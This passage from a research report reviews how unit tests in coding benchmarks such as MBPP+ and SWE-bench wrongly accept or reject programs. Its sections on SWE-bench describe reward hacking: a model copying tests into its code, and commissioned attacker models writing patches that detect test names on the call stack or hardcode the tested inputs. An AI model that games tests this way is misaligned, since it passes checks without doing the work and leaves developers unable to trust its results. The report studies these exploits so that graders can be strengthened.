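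The method relies on a correct reference solution. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, 10 of which were logic errors. One of the faulty solutions, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because a condition was missing brackets. They rewrote and tested every solution before using it to generate expected outputs.

The project later extended the method to MBPP. According to EvalPlus, the resulting MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as the original, or about 105 per task. Its maintainers have since cut it from 399 tasks to 378 because some tests inherited from MBPP were wrong.

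### Two rewards for the same training

Lower benchmark scores show that the original tests are lenient, but not whether a model that trains on them learns less. A preregistered experiment from July 2026 compared rewarding programs for passing the original tests with rewarding them for passing the extra tests from MBPP+. The researcher trained models in both arms with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks, using the same random seeds and amount of computation.

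The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for code. Each arm had five runs of 400 training steps, with a different seed for each run. The researcher then repeated the design with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researcher tested the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on: 128 from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and the researcher graded every program with the extra tests, regardless of which tests had determined the reward in training.

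Preregistration means fixing the questions, measures and thresholds before collecting the data, so that a researcher cannot choose them to suit the results. In this experiment, it covered the effect on unseen tasks, the prediction of where wrong programs would earn reward, and a later run twice as long. The paper labels the inspection of individual programs and the explanation of the results as exploratory.

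### An audit before training

Before training, the researcher had each untrained model write 16 programs for every task and ran the programs against both sets of tests. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 40%. If no program passes the original tests, the task gets no score.

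This quick check predicted well which tasks would have the most apparent false acceptances under the lenient reward. For each task, the researcher compared its leakiness with the share of rewarded programs in training that failed the extra tests. These programs are called apparent false acceptances because only inspection can establish whether they are wrong. For Qwen, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.80, where 1 would mean that they put the tasks in exactly the same order. Controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation.

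The audit flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. On those, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Both preregistered findings held for the other two models:

| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and later apparent false acceptances | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of rewards going to apparent false acceptances: flagged tasks minus the rest, in percentage points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |

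The prediction is less surprising because the audit and the training used the same tests and the models changed little in between. An exploit that a model discovers halfway through training would not appear among the untrained model's programs.

A leakiness score of zero is also weak evidence that a task's tests are sound. On one task for each model, the audit found no leakiness, but more than half of the later rewards went to apparent false acceptances. The untrained models had rarely solved these tasks, so each score was based on only one to four passing programs. Programs written during training revealed lenient tests on 74 tasks where the audit had found no leakiness.

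The audit is most useful for deciding which tests to repair first, since 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the apparent false acceptances. But it needs a second, stronger set of tests, and it cannot detect a mistake that both sets accept. For example, the faulty program for task 806 passes every extra test because the expected outputs came from that program.

### Higher reward, similar ability

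The preregistered question was whether the Qwen model would score at least 1.5 percentage points lower on unseen tasks when trained on the original tests than when trained on the extra tests. After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin.

The 1.5-point margin was generous, given how little the models learned. Training raised the Qwen model's scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased at least half of the gain. The limit of 0.75 points is stronger evidence, but it still allows a loss of about a third of the gain. For Llama, the interval on the unseen MBPP tasks alone extended past 1.5 points, so the experiment does not rule out a loss of that size on those tasks.

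The training reward was 8.37 points higher for Qwen models trained with the original tests than for those trained with the extra tests, although they were no better on unseen tasks. A developer watching only the training reward would have overestimated them. The researcher advises measuring ability on tasks outside the training set, and strengthening the tests mainly to make the reward a reliable measurement.

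In an exploratory analysis, the Qwen models trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse than the others on the 47 unseen MBPP tasks whose original tests were lenient, compared with 0.03 points on the remaining 81. Five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and without them the interval included zero. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern, doing 1.39 points better after training on the original tests. These results are too inconsistent to establish that lenient tests do lasting damage on particular kinds of task.

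### When the stricter tests are wrong

When a program passes the original tests but fails the extra ones, either the program or the extra tests may be wrong. The researcher therefore classified all 2,821 such apparent false acceptances from the Qwen runs, using written rules backed by evidence for each task. Only 1,342 of the programs (48%) were definitely wrong. In the same exploratory analysis, the share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though the researcher scrutinized the Llama programs least.

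The rest failed for reasons that the researcher did not count against the program:

- **Wrong expected outputs.** For task 806, the extra tests expect 0 for "Aaa", because the faulty reference solution returns 0. A correct program fails 48 of the 102 extra tests.
- **Invalid inputs.** One task specifies whole numbers, but three of its extra tests supply decimals, which crash some correct programs.
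- **Unstated requirements.** Another task asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter. Its reference solution also checks the remaining letters, so a program that follows the instructions fails 38 of 111 tests.
- **Time limits.** Some programs that correctly determine whether a number has an even count of divisors are too slow for the very large numbers in the extra tests.

One task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance. Its extra tests include an empty string, which the instructions do not mention. Of the 81 programs in question, 60 failed only that test, and the researcher classified those 60 as ambiguous.

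The dataset contains other mismatches of this kind. Task 790 in *sanitized mbpp* asks whether every even position in a list holds an even number, but the reference solution also requires odd numbers in the odd positions. Given the list [2, 2], a program that follows the instructions returns "True", but the reference returns "False". The two programs give the same results on all three original tests.

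The 48% figure is uncertain. It started at 69% and fell to 60% and then 48% as the researcher found more reasons to excuse a program. Two earlier attempts at labelling had failed. In one, the verdicts on 8 of 24 programs depended on faults in the tests, and in the other, further evidence overturned the labels on 6 of 20 programs marked as wrong. Since programs for the same task tend to fail for the same reason, the 95% interval runs from 36% to 60%.

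Averaging by task instead of by program gives a very different result. In the average task, 81% of the programs that appeared to be falsely accepted were actually wrong. The extra tests were therefore right about most tasks, but a few tasks with bad extra tests produced many mistaken failures. A developer who treated MBPP+ as the intended verdict would count about twice as many false acceptances as there were, and might try to repair the original tests for task 806 even though the extra ones are worse.

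These faults mean that the training experiment compared two imperfect rewards. The stricter arm had false rejections, since a correct program for task 806 could not earn any reward there. The experiment also used the extra tests to grade programs for the unseen tasks, which should, if anything, have favoured the models trained with extra tests. The difference of 0.20 points therefore does not show how much a model would gain from a perfect reward.

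### Why the lenient tests did little damage

About half of the apparent false acceptances were incorrect programs that earned the same reward as correct ones. In 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra tests. In those groups, GRPO reinforced only programs that the extra tests reject. This could have taught the models to write more such programs, but the exploratory evidence suggests that it didn't.

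For Qwen, apparent false acceptances made up 14.5% of rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. For DeepSeek, their share fell. The researcher also compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 11 tasks that kept producing apparent false acceptances. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' apparent false acceptances as among the trained models'. The count of nine depends on how one averages across the three models, but the models clearly made these mistakes before training.

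The lenient tests mostly failed to correct mistakes that the models were already making, and the models did not settle on a trick for passing them. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 definitely wrong programs differed from one another, and a search for signs of reward hacking in all three models found none.

An exploit may need more than 400 steps to spread, so the researcher preregistered a second test with 800 steps on the same 250 tasks, using three new seeds per arm for DeepSeek and Llama. The share of groups in which only apparent false acceptances earned reward did not grow in either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama test was too small to be conclusive. It had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points over the whole run.

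Lenient tests also make a different kind of error from the random noise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on MBPP. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its mistakes do not average out. In other experiments, deliberately injected consistent errors have made training collapse. The small effect here is therefore evidence only about these particular errors, which were concentrated in a minority of tasks and still let the models earn reward with correct programs on most of the others.

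### Larger models and easier exploits

Even a small model can learn to cheat. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), the prompt included MBPP's tests, and a model with half a billion parameters learned to copy them into its code. Its pass rate on the benchmark rose to 92%. That exploit was plainly visible and worked on every task, whereas the gaps in the July experiment differed from task to task.

Larger models may also gain more from better tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,300 competition problems, with around 200 varied tests for each. It reports that these tests led to fewer false acceptances and better generalisation than a more repetitive set. Competition problems have more special cases than MBPP's short exercises, and the tests for whole software repositories have more still.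 The July experiment covers neither kind of task, and its researcher does not claim that the result extends to larger models or longer tasks.

It does include some data on stronger models, though it did not train them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote four programs for each of MBPP+'s 378 tasks. Of the 1,442 that passed the original tests, 15% failed the extra ones, almost exactly the rate for the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A more capable model still writes wrong programs that the original tests accept, although more of its apparent false acceptances may be correct programs that faulty extra tests reject.

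In another exploratory test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and estimated how likely each was to be correct. It ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when the wrong one came from the small Qwen model, but only 62% of the time on its own programs. The two sets are not equivalent, because the researcher had confirmed that the small model's programs were wrong, while DeepSeek's had only failed the extra tests. A second large model was no better than DeepSeek at judging DeepSeek's programs, so the low score probably has more to do with the programs than with any tendency of a model to overrate its own work.

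## Wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench uses unit tests to grade changes to large software projects, where a fix in one file can break code in another, while MBPP's tests check one short function at a time. In each SWE-bench task, the model gets a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and the project's code from before a developer resolved the issue. The model edits the code without seeing the tests, and its patch counts as correct if every test passes. The developer's own fix is called the gold patch.

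SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that OpenAI released in 2024, after 93 developers screened tasks for vague issues and unfair tests. Training collections such as SWE-Gym use the same format and turn the test result into a reward, so weak tests can affect training as well as scores.

The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the gold patch, so they check that a submitted patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that a submitted patch has not broken anything. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed while resolving the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the projects' other tests on patches from three coding agents. On average, 7.8% of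 the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed a test that the gold patch passes.

### Three passing patches for one task

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When a site uses the PostgreSQL database, Django receives binary data as a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to raw bytes. Django did not convert this object properly. The hidden test wraps the word "memoryview" in such an object and checks that the same bytes come back.

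Rajan had a model write wrong patches for this task, and three of them passed:

| What the patch does with a memoryview | On the test's input | On binary data that is not text |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns the word "memoryview" | Correct | Wrong |
| Decodes the data as text, then converts the text back to bytes | Correct | Crashes |
| Copies the bytes | Correct | Correct |

The patch that copies the bytes calls a different Python method from the gold patch but produces the same result. The model had solved the task despite its instructions, but the first version of Rajan's audit counted this patch as an exploit.

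### Comparing each passing patch with the gold patch

Rajan published the audit in June 2026 and last revised it in November. It covers 49 tasks, all from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed wrong patches for each task in up to three rounds. In later rounds, it used the test logs from its failed attempts. Rajan ran 127 of the patches through SWE-bench's grading program, and 25 passed.

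The first version of the paper stopped there. The 25 patches came from 14 tasks, so it reported that 28.5% of the tasks were hackable, meaning that a wrong patch could pass their tests. The current version adds two comparisons with the gold patch:

1. **Text.** Five of the 25 patches made exactly the same changes as the gold patch.
2. **Execution.** For the other 20, a model wrote inputs, and Rajan ran both the patch and the gold patch on them. Two of the 20 matched the gold patch on every input, and 18 differed on at least one.

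Patches have to be executed because a correct patch can be worded differently from the gold patch. In another Django task, the gold patch saves a record using a variable called `db`, while the attacker's patch uses `schema_editor.connection.alias`. The surrounding function had already set `db` to that value, so the two patches do the same thing.

Three of the 14 tasks had passed only with the correct fix. Removing them leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Later papers still cite the original 28.5%.

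The same problem appeared in R2E-Gym, a training collection that Rajan also sampled. Eight supposed exploits passed the tests on four tasks, but five of them did what the gold patch does. Those labels are less reliable because Rajan had not stored the patches and had to rely on the attacker's descriptions.

### What counts as a hackable task

The rate depends on the attacker and on how large a difference from the gold patch has to be:

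| Attacker | Which passing patches count | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any that differ from the gold patch | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Only those that Rajan judged to be hacks after reading them | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Only those that differ on an input stated in the issue | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | Any that differ from the gold patch | 57.8% |
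| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | Any that differ from the gold patch | 32.0% |

Some of the exploits are blatant. One Astropy patch searched the call stack for the names of two tests and changed its behaviour only when called from one of them. A Django patch applied database security settings only when they matched the exact values in the test.

Other patches are debatable. One issue is about Django mishandling an empty list of fields. The gold patch fixes this for any empty collection, but the attacker's patch fixes it only for a list. Rajan classed this patch and six others as borderline. Counting only clear hacks lowers the rate to 16.3%.

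The 8.2% rate is the strictest and may be too low. A model wrote the inputs and labelled which of them came from the issue. For one Astropy task, Rajan's notes describe a patch that returns the wrong type of object in an example from the issue, but the model did not label this as a difference on an input stated in the issue.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 found far more exploits, but with more help, because Rajan showed it 30 lines of the gold patch. Teams testing their own graders would have that information, but since a model in training would not, the 32.0% rate is the better guide to what a model of that strength could find during training.

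No person read the 179 differing patches that Sonnet 5.5 produced, so some of them may be valid alternatives. On the other hand, model-written inputs can miss a real difference, and a stronger attacker or more attempts would probably find more exploits. In three runs, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 49 tasks at least once but only 29 at least twice. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and Claude models wrote both the attacks and the inputs used to check them.

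### Why an attacker writes the correct fix

The 28 correct repairs mentioned earlier, 31% of the attacker's passing patches, came from Sonnet 5.5 working without the gold patch. Rajan gives two possible reasons. The issues and their fixes have been public for years, so the model may have memorised some of them. Or the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. If a bug is a single wrong argument, for example, correcting it may be easier than satisfying the tests with a trick.

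The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations. Memorisation would matter less on private tasks, but short correct fixes would remain a problem for any similar audit. A text comparison takes almost no compute and catches exact copies.

### Different from the gold patch, but not necessarily wrong

Rajan compares patches by execution, following PatchDiff, a tool that Wang and colleagues built to study patches from agents trying to solve the tasks. PatchDiff finds the functions that a patch affects and asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to discard tests with unstable results.

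PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Impossible to decide | 51 (66.2%) |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. SymPy was rejecting ordinary points because a check wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch switched off the check whenever a certain setting was in use, so SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The gold patch repaired the check.

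Most of the undecidable patches involve details that the issue does not specify. In one issue, a plotting library crashes when a user saves a figure in Python's own storage format. An agent's patch stops the crash by leaving the figure's drawing surface empty after loading, while the gold patch keeps it available. The issue does not require either behaviour.

From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong. The estimate includes patches that failed the projects' other tests and counts undecidable patches as not wrong. Counting every patch that differs as wrong would give a share almost three times as large as counting only those known to be wrong. The same gap may exist in Rajan's results for Sonnet 5.5, where no person reviewed the differences.

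### Whether models score higher on hackable tasks

An attack shows that the tests can accept wrong patches, but models trying to solve the tasks may never submit such patches. Rajan looked for indirect evidence of whether they do in the results of 134 models on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks in its first run. On average, the models' pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that developers had rated equally difficult.

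Weak tests could explain this gap, but it could also arise because an attacker can hack only the tasks whose tests it can pass, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks in that run, by any means, and 28 of them were the hackable ones. If Rajan compared all 32 with the rest, the gap was 27.1 points, almost as large.

Random selections from the tasks that the attacker could pass produced a gap as large as the hackable tasks did about 9% of the time. Combining three runs strengthened the evidence. For tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked at least twice, random selections matched the gap only 1.4% of the time. Rajan calls the evidence that weak tests themselves raise scores real but modest.

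The first version of the paper reported a gap of 14.1 points as confirmation of its audit. Random selections produce a gap that large 8% of the time, and removing the three tasks that passed only with the correct fix lowers the gap to 7.6 points.

### Repair tests that reject the gold patch

Once an audit has found an exploit, the obvious fix is to add a test that rejects it. Rajan had a model write such tests for 11 tasks, three of which later turned out not to be hackable. A second model read each test and judged whether it would block the exploit.

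The judge reported seven repairs on the eight tasks that were actually hackable. Rajan then ran the new tests on both the gold patch and the exploits, and this confirmed only one of the seven repairs.

In a second run, Rajan checked every new test against the gold patch before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. One relied on a Django function decoding special characters, but the function encodes them. Another supplied the same argument twice, which causes a Python error. The judge had approved both kinds of test in the earlier run, reasoning about what the test code was meant to check and missing that it could not work.

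Running a test on the gold patch catches only the tests that are too strict. A test can also accept everything. Across four runs with different settings, the judge endorsed 92 tests, and execution could settle 61 of those cases:

| What execution showed | Tests |
|---|---|
| Accepts the gold patch and rejects the exploit | 31 |
| Rejects the gold patch | 14 |
| Accepts both | 16 |

The judge was therefore right about half the time. All 14 tests that rejected the gold patch came from the run without the extra check. To find the 16 useless tests, a builder has to run each test on the exploit it is supposed to block.

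With the gold-patch check in place, the judge reported five repairs and execution confirmed two. This is not a fair measure of the method, because Rajan's program read the exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits it targeted were not the ones from the audit. A separate script applied whatever parts of a patch it could, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message. Eight tasks are also too few to show which settings work best.

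The first version of the paper reported nine of 11 tasks repaired, based on the judge's verdicts. In later audits, Rajan counted an exploit as fixed only after running a new test that accepted the reference solution and rejected the exploit.

### Wrong patches that earned rewards in training data

The attacks used models told to cheat. To find out how often wrong patches earn rewards without such instructions, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a public collection of agent runs used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The 873 rewarded patches described earlier came from this collection, and a model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong.

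A second pass raised the number of wrong patches found in a collection of 5,016 runs to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan has a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. The rate was lower in a newer collection, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, where the review confirmed 9 wrong patches out of 384 (2.3%). One of them was meant to fix a program that draws random samples from a stream of data, but the program still returned the first items in their original order on the issue's example. Two others passed because the tests checked only unrelated changes that the developer had bundled with the fix, so a patch that ignores the issue earns full reward on those tasks.

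Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found a much higher rate of wrong patches among those that passed the tests in SWE-Gym. They collected 1,854 different passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted 26.1% as wrong. They could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct.

The two studies cover different mistakes. Rajan reviewed only patches that behaved differently from the gold patch on a case described in the issue. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if it failed to match the original code and the gold patch on a case where those two agree, meaning that it broke something that had worked before. A patch that resolves the issue but damages another feature could therefore count as wrong in their study and never reach review in Rajan's. An incomplete fix could be reviewed in Rajan's study but not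 count as wrong in theirs. The studies also used different policies and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues counted identical patches only once.

The verdicts in both studies come mainly from language models, although execution supports them. Zhang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if Claude and GPT models agreed that it was. Two of the researchers then each reviewed 15 of these patches without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed with the models on 10 patches and the other on 12. If those proportions held for all the patches counted as wrong, the rate would fall from 26.1% to between 17% and 21%, but 15 patches are too few for a firm correction.

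### Newer benchmarks and loose tolerances

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a harder benchmark of the same kind, which engineers spent 404 hours repairing before its release. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of its 642 tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and confirmed exploits on 23. A passing patch counted as a confirmed exploit only if it failed an additional test that the gold patch passed. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that could not be confirmed as right or wrong, so the true share of tasks this attacker exploited could be well above 23%.

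One exploit replaced a search-query rewriting program with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another task required a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Both exploits passed, although a user of either program would soon discover the problem.

The same attack succeeded less often on DeepSWE 1.1, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch. Rajan confirmed exploits on 9 of its 112 tasks (8.0%). The attacker succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science, both sets of command-line tasks, and only after reading the tests. These rates are lower bounds, because the attacker generally had only one attempt at each task in each setting.

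A failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound. For Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan also gave an agent up to an hour per task to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests. The agent scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. But the damaged outputs described earlier had exposed five loose graders in the same benchmark, and the agent attacked four of those five without success.

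The two methods find different faults. An attacking agent looks for a way to avoid the work, such as copying the expected answer. Damaging a correct output shows how much error the grader tolerates and which parts of the output it ignores. A model in training could benefit from that tolerance without looking for an exploit, since an inaccurate attempt would earn the same reward as an accurate one. Rajan repaired four of the five graders. Each of the four still accepts the reference output and now rejects the damaged versions.

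### Adding tests to the whole benchmark

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified from the issue, the code and the existing tests. When a patch and the gold patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found 26 tasks with insufficient tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong.

In one task, a plotting library should ignore missing values when it fits a curve. In the original test's data, both coordinates are missing at the same points. An agent's patch removed missing values from each coordinate separately, so it failed with an error when a point was missing only one coordinate.

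The researchers also found faults in the program that reads the test results. It misread the names of tests whose output ran over two lines, so some failures went unnoticed. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. Together with the extra tests, the corrections brought the total to 169.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first adds tests for code near the gold patch that existing tests do not reach. It then has a model write plausible wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected previously accepted patches on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

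In one task, Django must pass a database password to another program as text. The original test uses a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that fail when the password is a number. The gold patch converts the password to text. According to the paper's summary, the issue is a request to change how Django passes the password and does not mention numeric passwords, so it is debatable whether those 25 patches fail the task as stated.

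This kind of test can end up requiring a copy of the gold patch. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found that those for 53 tasks depended on details of the gold patch, and revised or removed them. They report this as a false rejection rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. The strengthened tests' actual false rejection rate is therefore unknown.

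Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *TestJack* by writing tests from the task's instructions. An agent examines a passing patch for requirements the patch may violate and writes tests for them. It keeps only tests that the gold patch passes. A second agent then discards any test that demands something the instructions do not ask for. This second agent is not allowed to use the gold patch to decide what the task requires.

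The three methods give very different results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Accepted patches that the new tests reject |
|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
| TestJack | 61 of 805 (7.6%) |

The figures for UTBoost and SWE-ABS come from the same patches, so they differ because of the tests. TestJack's patches came from a single, newer model, which may make fewer mistakes. TestJack's stricter rule for what counts as a requirement probably also lowers its rate.

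On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues' results differ from Rajan's. TestJack rejected 43.5% of 2,848 passing runs, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 (0.9%). But Rajan also found that 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened these differences and agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of those, a count Rajan describes as a lower bound. The studies used different models and runs, but most of the gap seems to come from deciding which differences matter.

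A test used for training has to work on every attempt at a task, including attempts its author never saw. Yao and colleagues tried this by reusing the tests written for a few patches on all the other patches for the same task. On three benchmarks, the reused tests rejected 63.6% of the passing runs, but the full audit of individual patches rejected only about half of those runs. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to instructions that leave some requirements unclear. If used as a reward, the reused tests could therefore reject many patches that the full audit would accept.

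## Correct patches that the tests reject in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In both benchmarks, a task's hidden tests come from the developer's change. The developer wrote or edited them to confirm that one particular fix works, but the benchmarks use them to grade every other fix too. The tests can check details that the issue doesn't mention, so a model can fail for making a different reasonable choice.

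A test is too strict when it checks a detail that neither the instructions nor the existing code settles. If the surrounding code follows a clear naming convention, for example, a careful developer would follow it too, so a test that requires it can be fair even if the instructions don't mention it.

### Names, messages, data types and extra behaviour

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task on pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show Python type hints, such as `a : String`. The developer's fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams without a function of that name will fail with an import error before the tests in that file run.

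Some tests require exact wording. An Astropy issue asks for an error that tells the user which required columns are missing. Wang, Xu and He (2026) point out in *PAIChecker* that the test accepts only one exact sentence, so a correct fix with a differently worded error fails.

A test can also reject a correct patch because of how it stores a value. One Django task is to restore the `maxlength` attribute on the username field of a login form. The test checks that Django stores the length as the integer 255, so a patch that stores the text "255" fails even though it produces the same web page. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) changed the test to check the page's HTML instead, and 22 of the 23 failed patches they regraded then passed.

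In other tasks, the tests cover behaviour that the issue does not ask for. A function in SymPy finds the values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when that remainder is 0. The developer fixed two other issues in the same change, which also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the model receives only the first. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

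### OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult tasks

OpenAI published these two examples in February 2026, with an audit of 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 of them:

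| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct work. Its breakdown supports this most clearly for the 75 tasks in the first two rows, or 54% of those audited.

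Both percentages apply only to the tasks OpenAI audited. A strong model often failed these tasks, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so the percentages may not hold for the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right about all 82 tasks they judged faulty, at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The share could be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks.

Wang, Xu and He checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand for mismatches between the issue and the developer's change, and found them in 13.6%. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 41.2% had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. They also counted some faults that do not make tests too strict, such as a developer's change that introduced new bugs.

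A model can sometimes pass an unfair test because it has memorized the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. A successful attempt is therefore weak evidence that a test is fair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

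### Two reviews of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its creators tried to prevent unfair tests by adding requirements to each issue, along with the names and signatures of any new functions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were nevertheless broken.

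An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

- **Agents.** Coding agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that might settle an unclear requirement. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
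- **Engineers.** Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers and the agents agreed on what kind of fault a task had in 74% of cases. OpenAI does not report how many tasks both reviews called broken, but since both covered the same 286 tasks, the number must be at least 163. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdicts on individual tasks, which others would need to find the exact number.

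The estimate of 30% is a share of tasks, including tasks whose tests are too lenient, so it is not a false rejection rate either. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The audit may also have missed broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it.

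### What it took to repair SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Before the last round of repairs, one language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. Four combinations of model and agent software also attempted every task, and another model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The two checks flagged 200 tasks. The comparison had missed 39 of the 54 tasks flagged through failed attempts. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

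Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, about two hours per flagged task, deciding whether the flags were right. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. A final review then changed 340 more tasks, but 223 of those changes affected only grading files, such as the list of tests to run.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
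| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions reveal the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers' rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour of the gold patch that a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They did not loosen tests to fit the instructions. If a test depended on how the developer had written the code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given the solution away.

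One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder. Two agents reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". The repaired instructions say to remove the ".app" ending. No agent had solved the original task, but all five systems tested on the repaired version solved it.

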